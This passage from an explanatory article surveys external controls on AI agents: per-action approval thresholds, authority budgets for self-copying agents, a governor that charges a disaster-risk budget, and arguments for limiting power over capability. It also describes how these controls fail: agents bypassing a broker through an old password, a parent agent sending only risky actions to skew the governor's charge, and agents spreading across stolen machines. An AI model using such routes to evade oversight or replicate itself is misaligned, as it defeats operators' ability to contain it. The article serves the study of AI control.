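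A system that permits payments would also have to check the amount and the recipient to catch this kind of misuse. Muruaga leaves such checks to other tools, but requires separate approval for actions whose impact score is above a threshold. Each approval applies only once, to that exact action. Experts can set the score's weights by ranking actions, or an organisation can estimate them from its past incidents.

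These checks also stop some legitimate work. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval. All the tests used artificial tasks, so the reduction could differ in a real company.

### A budget for the risk of disaster

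Copying an agent can multiply its authority to cause effects, just as it can multiply its money. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the conservation rule to agents that produce modified versions of themselves. The system divides an agent's remaining authority between the new versions and deactivates the old one in the same step. Restoring an earlier version doesn't restore authority that has already been used.

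The guarantee covers only effects that pass through a *broker*, a program that checks each request against the remaining authority. An agent with another route to the database, such as an old password, can bypass the broker.

Zhu and Wang suggest that their system could also divide a budget for risk. They refer to Molly Wang's *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), which proposes limiting the probability that a whole tree of agents causes a disaster. The operator first defines what counts as a disaster and sets the highest acceptable probability, say 1%. Agents can then explore freely in a *sandbox*, where outside controls prevent them from causing that disaster. This exploration uses computing resources but none of the risk budget.

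When an agent asks to do something irreversible in the real world, a program called the *governor* decides whether to allow it. If it does, it first deducts an upper limit on the probability that this action causes a disaster. If the allowances for successive actions are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

probability of any disaster ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ total risk budget.

The inequality holds even if the actions share a cause of failure, because the probability that at least one event happens is never greater than the sum of the events' separate probabilities. If the budget is 1% and each change to the company's live database uses 0.2%, the tree can make five changes, whether 20 agents or all 5,461 worked on them in sandboxes.

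Setting the charge is the hard part, because the charge must be a true upper limit given everything the governor knows, including why the agents chose this action. Molly Wang shows how an average can mislead. Suppose half of all proposed changes are harmless and the other half each have a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster. The average is 0.2%, but if a parent agent forwards only the difficult cases, all five approved changes may come from the dangerous half. The total risk could then be as much as 2%, although the governor would record only 1%.

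Testing can support a small charge, but to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, an operator would need about 1,500 independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the actions that agents actually submit. As Molly Wang notes, a score from a model that monitors other agents isn't enough by itself, so someone still has to show that the score is a valid limit on the risk.

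Her analysis also shows why the number of agents with real-world authority matters more than the number in sandboxes. Suppose each agent with authority tries out 20 ideas, and the governor gives authority to 4% of the agents working on them. Each agent with authority then produces an average of 0.8 others, and the expected total, including the root, is

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the share rises to 4.5%, the expected total doubles to 10. At 5%, each agent with authority produces one more such agent on average, and the expected total is infinite. Above that point, a tree without a depth limit can keep growing forever, and making each action safer can't reduce the probability of disaster below a certain level. The risk budget avoids this because the governor stops granting authority once the budget runs out. So far, Molly Wang has tested the idea only in simplified simulations.

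### Can people limit an agent's power without limiting its capability?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for controls of this kind in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and they think stopping capability from turning into power is more promising than relying on giving the system the right goals. They point to established methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers and *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. A common opposing view is that safety depends on the system's goals, because people can't prevent a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power.

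Some evidence supports limits outside the model. An AWS quota of 5 vCPUs blocks a launch that would exceed it, however capable the model that requested it. samiopenlife's agent could write articles and bid for work, but it still depended on websites and customers that turned it away. In some of Muruaga's tests, the attacker already controls the model and chooses its next action. The rules outside the model still stopped every attempt to send data to an outsider in four simulated workplaces.

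But useful work often requires dangerous permissions. Least privilege can stop a research agent from deleting customer records, but an agent whose job is to delete expired records needs that permission. The 60.4% of direct-harm attacks that got past Muruaga's rules relied on permissions of this kind.

A capable agent can also gain power that nobody granted it, for example by using a flaw in a stranger's server to take over a machine that doesn't appear in any quota or budget. People deliberately give other agents power, as in the Conway project. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud providers and governments can make independent agents rarer but can't rule them out, since agents can spread across providers and countries.

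Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which includes limiting the damage from failures that controls don't prevent and strengthening defences outside the AI system. For example, they argue that a model often can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and other protections for the recipient matter more. By the same reasoning, a company should keep backups that its agents can't delete, and its bank should hold unusual payments for review. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over power to AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, partly because of regulation.

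This answer works well for a deleted database with a good backup. It is less convincing for agents running on stolen machines, because defenders would have to remove the agents faster than they could copy themselves, and there is little public evidence about how fast either happens. The expectation of slow adoption also fits a hospital better than a hobbyist with a cloud account. The operator in the DN42 case gave an agent an AWS key that allowed it to spend thousands of dollars in a day, and no regulator or employer stopped this.
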